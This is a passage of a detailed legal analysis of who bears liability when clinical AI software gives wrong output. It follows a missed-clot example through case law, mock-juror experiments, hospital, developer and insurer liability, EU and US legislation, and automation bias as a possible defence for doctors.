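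Missing records can also count against whoever should have kept them. English courts may infer negligence when a doctor departs from established protocols without explanation, and Berz argues that they can draw similar inferences when a party fails to preserve information about an AI system that was under its control. If the hospital had updated the clot software without keeping a record of the old version's output, the court could draw such an inference against the hospital. It would be unfair to do the same to the emergency doctor, who probably had no say in what the system stored.

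The patient normally bears the burden of proof throughout. Usback suggests that Queensland could change this by presuming a breach until the healthcare provider proves otherwise. Under that rule, a doctor with no record of their reasons could lose simply because neither side can prove what happened.

### What courts have decided

No reported judgment in the United States, Australia or England appears to have decided whether a doctor was negligent in relying on wrong output from a modern AI tool. The nearest cases involve other kinds of software. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 American court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some outside health care. They found that courts did not seem to distinguish AI from traditional software, so a ruling on traditional software may affect claims about AI.

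They sorted the medical cases into three groups:

- **Software that manages care or resources.** In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the claim was that a confusing screen led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.
- **Software that physicians consult when deciding on care.** The missed clot belongs here.
- **Software inside a device.** In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine.

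The closest case to the missed clot is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Physicians used a heart-screening program on a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects. The program wrongly classified him as "normal", the physicians followed its output, and he died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the program's recommendation or reached the right conclusion independently. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence agreement left the final decision to physicians.

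*Sampson* shows that a patient can bring such a claim, not that the physicians were negligent. It also suggests that relying on software does not by itself defeat the claim. The family history helps the patient's side because it was a reason to doubt the result regardless of how the program worked. The chest pain and breathlessness that prompted the scan gave the emergency doctor in the missed-clot case a similar reason for doubt.

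According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sokol reported in September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. These claims may never produce a judgment, since most malpractice claims settle. Few cases on AI harm of any kind have reached the courts, according to *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court.

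Lawsuits over new medical technology normally take some time to appear. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years and the first over MRI after four. In the meantime, doctors have to rely on general principles and the advice of those who defend them. British medical defence organisations warn that a faulty AI tool is no defence to negligence and that doctors should treat AI as "just another tool" (Pye, 2026, *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn*).

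### How mock jurors judge doctors who follow AI

Because courts have decided so few of these cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Unlike jurors, the participants read a short description and answer alone, without hearing rival experts or debating the case. In England, and usually in Australia, a judge, not a jury, would decide the case. The experiments are most useful for predicting what American lawyers will expect from a jury when they negotiate a settlement.

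In March 2020 Tobia and colleagues recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story based on Price's article. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version, so the AI's advice was wrong when the physician accepted it and right when the physician rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

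Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judges appoint. A higher score means that participants found the decision more reasonable:

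| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepts advice to give the higher dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejects advice to give the higher dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejects advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

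Americans in 2020 judged the same treatment more favourably when the AI had recommended it. The AI's recommendation raised the physician's rating by 1.22 points, whether the physician gave the standard dose (5.77 against 4.55) or the higher one (5.09 against 3.87). Giving the standard dose rather than the higher one raised the rating by only 0.68 points. When the AI recommended the higher dose, physicians who gave the standard dose scored lower than those who followed the advice, which counts against the view that standard care is the doctor's best protection.

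Tacconelli and colleagues report that they replicated this result. They found the same order among Americans, but the effect was much smaller. The AI's support added about 0.4 points in 2023, a third of what it added in 2020. When the AI recommended the higher dose, the scores for accepting and rejecting its advice no longer differed significantly. The smaller effect may reflect a change in attitudes to AI or the researchers' rewording of the question. Either way, it would be risky for a doctor to rely on jurors' goodwill towards AI.

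Another set of experiments concerns missed diagnoses, which are closer to the missed clot. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. For the brain bleed, the share who sided with the patient depended on what they had heard about AI:

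| What participants heard about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Over 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and its negative results are wrong at a stated rate | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had found the bleed. They were only slightly more lenient when the AI had also missed it, and with fewer than 300 people in each group, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. Telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong helped the radiologist more. They may have concluded that a bleed missed by both the AI and a radiologist must have been hard to see.

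The same group then tested whether the order of work matters, and Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reported the results in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without the AI, even though they missed the bleed both times.

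This gives radiologists a legal reason to read a scan before they see the AI's result, in addition to any effect on automation bias. It might also encourage them to agree with the AI even when they think it is wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then have extra scans and tests that the radiologist thought unnecessary.

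The emergency doctor who missed the clot could point out that the software missed it too, and that only one in seventy of its negative readings is wrong. Similar information helped the radiologist in Bernstein's experiment, but that radiologist had examined the scan, and the emergency doctor may not have opened it. A jury could also take the error rate as evidence that the doctor knew the software missed clots and still sent the patient home without a second look.

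## What hospitals, developers and insurers bear

If the patient wins a claim over the missed clot, the emergency doctor is unlikely to pay the compensation personally. A hospital or insurer usually pays first, then tries to recover part of it from whoever else was at fault. The patient can sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer together. In England and Australia, a patient suing for personal injury can collect the whole award from any liable defendant, under a rule called joint and several liability. Many American states have restricted the rule, so a defendant there may owe only a share of the award, and the patient then loses whatever an insolvent defendant cannot pay.

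### When the hospital pays

A hospital that employs an emergency doctor is vicariously liable for the doctor's negligence at work, even if the hospital did nothing wrong. Usback confirms that in Australia this includes negligent decisions influenced by AI.

Many American emergency doctors work for staffing companies, and a hospital is not normally liable for contractors. Courts in many states make an exception if the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for the hospital, as most emergency patients would.

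A hospital that has paid for a doctor's mistake rarely recovers the money from the doctor. English law allowed this kind of recovery in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), where an employer's insurers recovered damages from a lorry driver who had reversed into his own father. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to use it except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. New South Wales abolished the employer's right by statute, except in cases of serious and wilful misconduct.

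The hospital also has its own duties. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1993), a hospital spread over two sites took more than an hour to get a senior obstetrician to a woman in labour with twins, and the second twin suffered brain damage. The English Court of Appeal held the authority liable because its system for summoning doctors had failed. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital must maintain adequate equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee the care they give, and adopt and enforce adequate rules.

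These duties extend naturally to AI. A hospital could be negligent if it bought clot software without checking that the software works on its own scanners, failed to compare the software's readings with the radiologists' final reports, or left the emergency department with no radiologist to call. Usback suggests that every hospital appoint an officer responsible for its use of AI. This would also help a patient's lawyer, because the officer would have to explain what the hospital knew.

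American hospitals will find it harder to claim they knew nothing about some of their AI tools. Since 2025, companies that supply predictive AI as part of certified record systems have had to disclose information about it to users, according to the American Medical Association. The rule does not cover AI that doctors use outside those systems, and it doesn't help an emergency doctor if the information stops at the hospital's IT department.

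The most obvious fault in the missed-clot case would be the lack of a rule requiring a radiologist to confirm a negative reading before discharge. American courts sometimes assess a missing precaution with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. In the earlier examples, one in seventy negative readings was wrong, and prompt treatment spared 20 out of every 100 patients with a missed clot. If the radiologist would catch every clot, *P* is 1/70 × 0.2, or about 0.29%. Suppose serious harm costs $1 million and two more hours in an emergency bed cost $100. The wait then prevents an expected loss of about $2,860 per patient. Even if the radiologist caught only half of the clots, the rule would be worth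 many times its cost.

Courts use the formula as a guide and seldom put numbers into it. In a crowded department, holding patients for two hours might also delay the care of others, which would raise *B*, but the hospital would need evidence of that.

A hospital that requires doctors to use the software takes on more of the risk. It can no longer argue that the doctor chose the tool, and a court can examine its decision to require it. If the hospital also tells doctors to discharge patients based on a negative reading, a doctor who obeys may have acted reasonably, and the patient's best claim is then against the hospital for its rule. The American AMA would shift liability to the hospital in that case, but existing negligence law can produce a similar result. A doctor who followed the rule despite an obvious warning sign, such as a dangerously low oxygen level, could still be negligent.

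### Claims against the developer

The patient can sue the developer for negligence, but must prove that it designed, tested or described the software carelessly. Product liability may be easier to prove because it focuses on whether the product was defective, and in many such claims the patient need not show that anyone was careless. However, legislators and judges developed these rules for physical goods, which can make them difficult to apply to software.

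American law is unsettled on whether software is a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product mainly as tangible personal property. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm estimating the risk of releasing a defendant before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. The algorithm gave a judge information and guidance, much as decision support does for a doctor. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot app proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Clot software falls between these cases because it produces information but the FDA regulates it as a device.

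In Britain the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to "goods", and it is unclear whether that includes software a hospital downloads. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to report late that year. Australian consumer law already counts computer software as goods, but a developer that runs the software on its own servers could still argue that it supplies a service. Usback says the law does not explicitly cover healthcare AI and wants it updated.

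Even if a court treats the software as a product, the patient has to show that it was defective, and one missed clot does not prove that. American courts generally recognise defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is unlikely, because every copy of the software is the same unless something corrupted the installation. To prove a design defect, the patient usually needs to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

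Such a design is easy to describe for clot software, because the developer could have set it to report a clot on weaker evidence. The cost is more false alarms. These invented figures are for 1,000 scans, 200 of which show a clot:

| Setting | Clots missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | 12 | 80 |
| More sensitive | 6 | 160 |

The patient's expert would have to persuade the court that finding six more clots justified 80 more false alarms. The developer would reply that false alarms lead doctors to prescribe unnecessary blood thinners and to ignore the software. The patient would have a stronger case if a newer method could have found the extra clots without more false alarms, or if the design encouraged doctors to rely on the software too much (discussed in the next section).

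FDA permission to sell a device does not necessarily block a claim against the developer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims over devices that have received the agency's full pre-market approval. But most AI devices reach the market by a quicker route, in which the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court allowed claims over a device cleared this way.

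### The learned intermediary rule

A developer can also be liable for failing to warn about a product's risks. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, American courts usually let the maker meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. The doctor, known as the "learned intermediary", is expected to understand the risk, weigh it for the particular patient and explain what the patient needs to know.

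In the case of the missed clot, the rule could shift the loss towards the doctor. If the developer told users in writing that the software misses one clot in seventeen and that a radiologist must confirm every negative reading, it has a good defence to a failure-to-warn claim. The same document is then evidence that the emergency doctor ignored the warning.

But the rule makes sense only if the warning reaches someone who can act on it. A surgeon who implants a device normally chooses it and reads about its risks. With the clot software, the hospital chose the product and may have filed the manual in the radiology department, while the emergency doctor saw four words on a screen. A court could reasonably ask whether the developer should have put the warning beside the result. A developer can also meet the FDA's labelling requirements and still tell doctors too little. The American Medical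 Association points out that these requirements are generally looser for devices than for drugs, and that the agency has not tailored them to AI.

Autonomous AI may fall outside the rule. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine given at a mass immunisation clinic. The court held that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the people being vaccinated, because no doctor was weighing the risk for each of them. A patient is in a similar position if an app issues the prescription without a doctor supervising each case.

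### The European Union's new rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for death or injury caused by a defective product, whether or not it was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the applicable rules depend on when the product reached the market, so the 1985 directive still governs older products. If a hospital installed clot-detection software in early 2026 and the same product misses a clot in 2028, the patient may have to rely on the older rules.

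Suppose the missed clot happened in an EU country and the new rules applied. The patient would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but would have more help than in most American courts:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence (Article 9). If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product is defective (Article 10).
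- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, the court presumes the defect. It can presume causation on the same basis. The developer may rebut either presumption.
- The developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the doctor should have phoned the radiologist (Article 13). It may still be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law.
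- No contract can exclude or limit the developer's liability to the patient (Article 15).

A missed finding does not by itself make a product defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", taking account of its instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. A developer that disclosed its error rate will argue that nobody was entitled to expect perfection. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It usually cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if its own software update caused it.

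Hospitals might come under the directive too. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that built its own clot detector, or retrained a commercial one on its own scans, could therefore face liability without fault. A public hospital might argue that it was not acting "in the course of a commercial activity", which the definition of putting a product into service requires.

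Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. As of August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany published its Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline.

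The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. In a country that missed the deadline, a patient would have to sue under existing law, which the courts must interpret to fit the directive as far as they can. The patient might also have a claim against the state for its delay.

German courts will be able to order third parties, as well as the developer, to disclose evidence. In a claim over the missed clot, third parties could include the hospital if it holds the software's logs. However, they may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court will not presume a defect because they refused.

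The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that the European Commission made in September 2022, would have helped patients whose claims depend on someone's fault, such as a claim against a hospital for using AI carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission officially withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. A year later, members of the Parliament were still divided over reviving AI liability rules, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

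Italy has since acted alone. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI a rebuttable presumption of causation and lets them claim directly from liability insurers. In other EU countries, a patient may have an easier case against the software's developer than against the hospital that misused the software.

### Contracts that move the cost back

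Hospitals and developers can agree between themselves who bears a loss. A disclaimer may state that the software does not diagnose and that the clinician makes every decision. In *Sampson*, the heart-screening case, a licence term of that kind helped the developer escape the ordinary negligence claim. Another common term caps what the developer owes its customer, often at a year's fees. In an indemnity clause, one side promises to reimburse the other for claims by third parties. If the hospital indemnifies the developer against claims arising from clinical use, it may have to pay for the developer's mistakes as well as its own.

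A law that stops a company from escaping liability to an injured person may still let it recover the compensation from another company by contract. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a firm hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. The hire contract made the customer responsible for the driver's negligence. The English Court of Appeal upheld the term because the victim's widow could still recover in full, and the only dispute was over which company should pay.

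A large hospital group can negotiate these terms. Usback recommends that AI suppliers indemnify hospitals and carry professional indemnity insurance until Australia updates its consumer law. A family doctor who clicks "accept" to start using an AI scribe has much less bargaining power, and accepting may also create a gap in her insurance. Liability policies commonly exclude liability that the policyholder has only because of a contract. If she promised to pay the developer's losses, her insurer might cover the patient's claim against her but refuse the developer's claim under the indemnity.

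### Dividing $1 million

In a hypothetical case, a patient suffers harm valued at $1 million. The emergency doctor failed to call the radiologist, the hospital had no rule on confirming negative readings, and the developer, without telling anyone, had released an update that made the software less accurate. A court finds all three liable and assigns 30% of the responsibility to the doctor, 45% to the hospital and 25% to the developer.

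The patient collects the full sum from the hospital, except in the last two cases, where the doctor's insurer also contributes directly. All the figures are illustrative:

| Arrangement | Hospital | Doctor's insurer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital employs the doctor | $750,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| As above, with the developer's liability to the hospital capped at $60,000 | $940,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
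| As above, but with a full indemnity from the hospital instead of a cap | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The doctor is an independent contractor | $450,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| The doctor is a contractor and the developer is insolvent | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |

The court divides fault the same way in every row. In the first three, the hospital pays the doctor's 30% because it employs the doctor. In the last, the developer is insolvent, so the hospital and the doctor's insurer split its 25% in proportion to the hospital's and doctor's shares of fault. In a state without joint and several liability, the hospital would pay only $450,000 and the insurer $300,000, and the patient would not recover the remaining $250,000.

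The cap protects the developer only if the patient collects from the hospital, because it limits what the developer owes the hospital and the patient never agreed to it. If the patient collected the whole $1 million from the developer, the developer could recover $750,000 from the hospital but would still pay its full $250,000. Under the indemnity, the hospital bears everything, whichever of them the patient sues.

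These percentages are much harder to predict than their precision implies. English judges divide responsibility as they find "just and equitable", and no reported decisions show how they would weigh a doctor's missed phone call against a developer's silence. Parties who settle therefore have to guess how a court would divide responsibility.

### What doctors' insurance covers

Whether a doctor needs personal cover for the missed clot depends on where the doctor works. In England, NHS Resolution's schemes cover the NHS work of hospitals and general practices. Australian states normally cover doctors employed by their public hospitals. Private doctors in both countries, and many doctors in the United States, rely on their own insurer or medical defence organisation. A hospital's cover for negligence claims may not include help with a licensing board investigation, so a doctor may want separate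 cover for that.

Guidance from these organisations may not tell doctors what they most need to know, which is whether their insurance covers their use of AI. MDA National's *Understanding AI in Healthcare*, from an Australian indemnity insurer, repeats the boards' message that doctors remain accountable, recommends that practices adopt an AI governance policy, and provides an advice line. But it does not set out which uses of AI the insurer covers or excludes, so a doctor would have to read the insurance policy or phone the insurer to find out.

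In Britain, it can be harder to establish whether a doctor is covered because some defence organisations, including Medical Protection, offer discretionary indemnity instead of an insurance contract. Members can ask for help with a claim but have no contractual right to it. The organisation can therefore help with new kinds of claim that insurance policies don't mention, but it can also decline.

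American malpractice policies often pay up to a fixed sum per claim and a larger sum per year. Many are "claims-made", meaning they cover claims patients make while the policy is in force. An error in an AI-drafted note may not hurt anyone for several years, by which time the doctor may have retired or changed insurer. The doctor would then need extended cover for earlier work. AI gives doctors another reason to check their cover, though these issues are not specific to AI.

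A malpractice policy with no terms on AI will often cover an ordinary negligence claim against the doctor, since the patient is still suing over medical care. Cover is less certain if the doctor used software outside its intended purpose, or if the software acted without the insured doctor's involvement.

Developers can have larger gaps in their insurance. General liability policies often exclude professional services, and policies for technology errors often exclude bodily injury, so a developer might have no cover for a missed clot. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has also released optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. Reed Smith advises companies selling in the EU to check their product, cyber and technology policies against the new directive. These gaps matter to patients too, because a judgment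 against an uninsured start-up may be worth very little.

Doctors mostly make their mistakes separately, so a company that insures thousands of them can predict its yearly losses fairly well. Insurers have reason to be more cautious about software, because a faulty update can cause the same error in every hospital that installs it. If the developer's policy pays at most $3 million a year and each injured patient is owed $400,000, the money runs out during the eighth claim.

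### Who pays when the AI acts alone

The best-known developer to accept liability for autonomous AI is the company Michael Abramoff founded, now called Digital Diagnostics. In 2018 the FDA authorised its software for primary care, where it checks retinal photographs and determines which patients with diabetes need a referral. The company has said it carries malpractice insurance for the software's diagnoses.

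Accepting liability can make commercial sense because the developer spreads the cost over every test. In another invented example, a company performs 100,000 tests a year and one in 50,000 leads to a payment of $400,000. It expects to pay $800,000 a year, or $8 a test. A clinic that performs 500 tests a year would face a claim about once a century, but that claim could ruin it. The developer can also reduce claims by improving the software, while the clinic can do little except stop using it.

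The promise covers only the software's own errors, so a clinic that photographs the wrong patient or never sends the referral remains liable for that mistake. Such a promise is also easier to make for software that answers a single question about a single disease than for a general chatbot, because nobody can list all the mistakes a chatbot might make.

Payment rules could make it easier for other developers to take on liability. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the agency that runs Medicare proposed in July 2026 to create a separate payment category for clinical software, which would include AI that reads retinal images. Medicare's fees to doctors already include an amount for liability costs. If a developer takes over the liability, there is a good argument that the payment for it should go to the developer.

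Utah has made insurance a condition of its prescribing pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that before enrolling a patient, a company must self-insure or hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers clinical risks initiated by AI. The company may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in its user terms. The state has relaxed some of its licensing rules for the pilots, but patients can still sue. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires Doctronic to protect the state agencies from the cost of any claims.

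Allowing companies to self-insure weakens the requirement. A hospital group that self-insures can draw on large reserves, but a young company may not have enough money to pay a claim. Patients would be better protected if Utah required self-insured companies to set aside a minimum sum solely for claims.

Every prescription in these pilots also goes out under the licence of a physician, whom the state describes as the prescriber of record. The patient can therefore name the physician in a lawsuit, but the physician may not have been negligent. According to Holland & Knight, Nolla Health can move to lighter review once its software agrees with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and has missed no situation that required a doctor. Once physicians check only a sample, a patient may have a severe reaction to a prescription that the physician never saw. The patient could claim that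 the physician approved an unsafe protocol or supervised the system badly. If the protocol and supervision were sound, the claim would have to be against the company for its software.

Courts have not decided whether the company then has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor. Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who reviewed the software cases with Guha, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that this is mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic told Fortune that its malpractice policy ensures that the AI meets the same legal standard as a doctor. An insurance policy cannot ensure this, because it only pays for liability that the law imposes. A court would still have to decide whether to judge the software as it would judge a doctor or to ask whether the product was defective.

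The choice would affect patients. A doctor who prescribed a cream despite an allergy in the patient's record would very probably be negligent. If the app did so, the company could argue under product liability that its software makes this mistake less often than doctors do and is therefore as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. John Whyte of the American AMA favours judging AI by the standard for doctors. He told the Los Angeles Times, as HealthDay reported, that AI practising medicine by itself should be held to very high standards, "just as humans are". Utah says its newer pilot with August AI, which renews prescriptions, has clearer liability provisions, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. But even a clear contract between Utah and a company cannot determine how a judge decides a patient's claim.

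### Bills to limit or extend developers' liability

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would give developers immunity from some civil claims over AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in serving clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about its system, including its known limits, and keep that information up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing, and professionals would keep their existing duties to patients and clients.

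The argument for the bill is that doctors cannot judge a tool without information developers often withhold, and that immunity would give developers a reason to release it. But disclosure helps only with errors a doctor can do something about. A published error rate might persuade the emergency doctor to phone the radiologist, but it would not help a primary care doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph. Immunity would also remove much of the developer's financial reason to reduce errors it had already disclosed.

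In the $1 million example, the developer would probably lose the immunity because it concealed the fall in accuracy. If it had published the new error rate promptly, it might have paid nothing, and the hospital or the patient would have borne its $250,000 share.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed almost the opposite in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective ones. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. The patient with the missed clot would no longer have to argue that software is a product, but showing that this software was defective would be as hard as before.

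## Whether automation bias can excuse a doctor

The emergency doctor's lawyer could try to use the experiments on automation bias to defeat the patient's claim altogether. At its best, the defence goes like this:

1. Experiments have repeatedly shown that people accept wrong advice from software.
2. They include competent and experienced doctors, and even doctors trained to look for the software's errors.
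3. A reasonably competent doctor in the same position would therefore probably have accepted the wrong reading too.
4. A doctor who does what a reasonably competent doctor would have done has not breached the standard of care.
5. Therefore, the emergency doctor is not liable.

The argument's weak point is its third premise. Good evidence supports the first two, though few of the experiments involved emergency doctors, and the fourth is a fair summary of the law.

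### Why a common error can still be negligent

The standard of care concerns what doctors should do, which experiments on their behaviour don't measure. A survey showing that most drivers glance at their phones would not help a driver who hit a cyclist while doing so. Berz explains that because the standard is objective, English courts do not have to adjust it to each defendant's psychology and experience. The courts make exceptions for children and disabled people, but a weakness that most professionals share would hardly justify another.

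Inexperience doesn't lower the standard either, although inexperienced readers did worst in the imaging experiments. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleading oxygen readings. The English Court of Appeal judged him by the standard expected of someone in his post, but found that he had met it by asking a senior colleague to check his work. The emergency doctor could similarly have phoned the radiologist.

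In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), a pathologist missed a skin cancer in a biopsy. The hospital's expert thought a competent pathologist could have made the same mistake, but the judge found negligence.

Pleading automation bias can even make the doctor's position worse, because it comes close to admitting a breach of the duty to seek and weigh evidence. Lawyers Weekly's *Medical negligence in the age of AI diagnostics* argues that clinicians who delegate their judgement to an algorithm without adequate review have not discharged their duty of care but "outsourced it". Usback likewise thinks Australian courts are unlikely to accept sole reliance on AI as a defence. Glenn Cohen told Payne that the most important question is whether the doctor departed from the standard of care and caused harm, and that whether automation bias or something else led to the decision is less central.

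The doctor would also struggle to prove that the bias caused this particular error. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a single decision is rarely enough to demonstrate the bias. In Jabbour's experiment, for example, clinicians were wrong 27.0% of the time without AI and 38.3% with the biased model. If the biased advice never corrected anyone's mistake, it caused 11.3 of every 38.3 errors, or about 30%, so a clinician who erred after seeing it would more likely than not have erred anyway.

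In the small study of brain aneurysms, the same calculation gives 52% for inexperienced readers and 25% for moderately experienced ones. Only the inexperienced readers, at just over half, could say that the software probably caused their error.

### A known risk calls for precautions

Doctors are not liable for dangers that nobody knew about at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a hospital had stored glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in disinfectant. The disinfectant seeped in through invisible cracks and paralysed two patients. The hospital was not liable because the profession didn't know this could happen when the patients were injured in 1947.

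Every experiment that supports automation bias as a defence also makes the risk better known, and a known risk calls for precautions. Berz notes that courts also consider any relevant knowledge a defendant has beyond the ordinary, so a doctor who has taken a course on AI errors could be in a weaker position than a colleague who hasn't. Avoiding such courses would still be a poor strategy. The American Medical Association warned in 2024 that claiming ignorance of a system will probably weaken a defence, and a court could apply the same reasoning to a doctor who claims not to have known that people trust software too much.

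A doctor can't simply decide not to be biased at the moment of the error, but could still be at fault for having no routine for negative readings, such as opening the images first or always calling the radiologist before a discharge. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel is at fault for having carried on driving when tired. A doctor who followed a sensible routine and was still misled has a much better case, because the law requires reasonable care and no known safeguard eliminates the bias.

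### When the evidence helps the doctor

Where peer opinion sets the standard, the doctor has to show that responsible colleagues approve of relying on the software in those circumstances. Evidence that colleagues make the same mistake does not show this, because radiologists who followed a wrong suggestion in an experiment would be unlikely to defend doing so as good practice. But if emergency doctors generally accept that low-risk patients can go home after a negative reading, the experiments could help to explain how a doctor who carefully followed that practice still missed a clot.

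Evidence of automation bias is most useful when the doctor looked at the scan but had little time. The court must then decide whether a careful doctor would have seen the clot, and experts who already know where it is cannot judge that well. The defence could instead give the scan, mixed in with others, to a new group of emergency doctors under the same time limit. Half would see the software's wrong reading and half would not.

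Suppose 80% of doctors miss the clot when they see the software's reading, but only 30% miss it when they don't. The patient will argue that most competent doctors can see this clot, while the doctor will argue that the standard of care depends on the circumstances, including the software's reading.

The fair comparison probably depends on whether the emergency doctor could have opened the images before looking at the AI result. If so, the doctor should be compared with doctors who read the scan unaided. If the hospital's system always displayed the result first, the comparison should be with doctors who also saw it. In that case, the evidence helps the emergency doctor and gives the patient a reason to sue whoever designed or configured the system.

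Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting decisions will usually cost too much. They think courts are more likely to hear from experts who review the working conditions and the records, including time stamps. A log showing that the doctor closed the scan after four seconds would support the claim that the doctor barely looked, but it would not show whether the cause was automation bias, haste or an inability to read the scan.

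### Excuse, mitigation and apportionment

If a defence of automation bias succeeds, the doctor has not breached the standard of care and owes no damages. Evidence too weak to establish the defence may still reduce a professional penalty or the doctor's share of the damages.

Mitigation applies mainly to discipline. The doctor admits falling short and asks the board for a lighter sanction. Boards generally want to know whether a doctor understands what went wrong and is likely to repeat it. Evidence of automation bias can suggest that the doctor made a predictable mistake and was not indifferent to the patient. A doctor who now opens every scan before looking at the software's result can address the board's concerns better than one who only cites the research.

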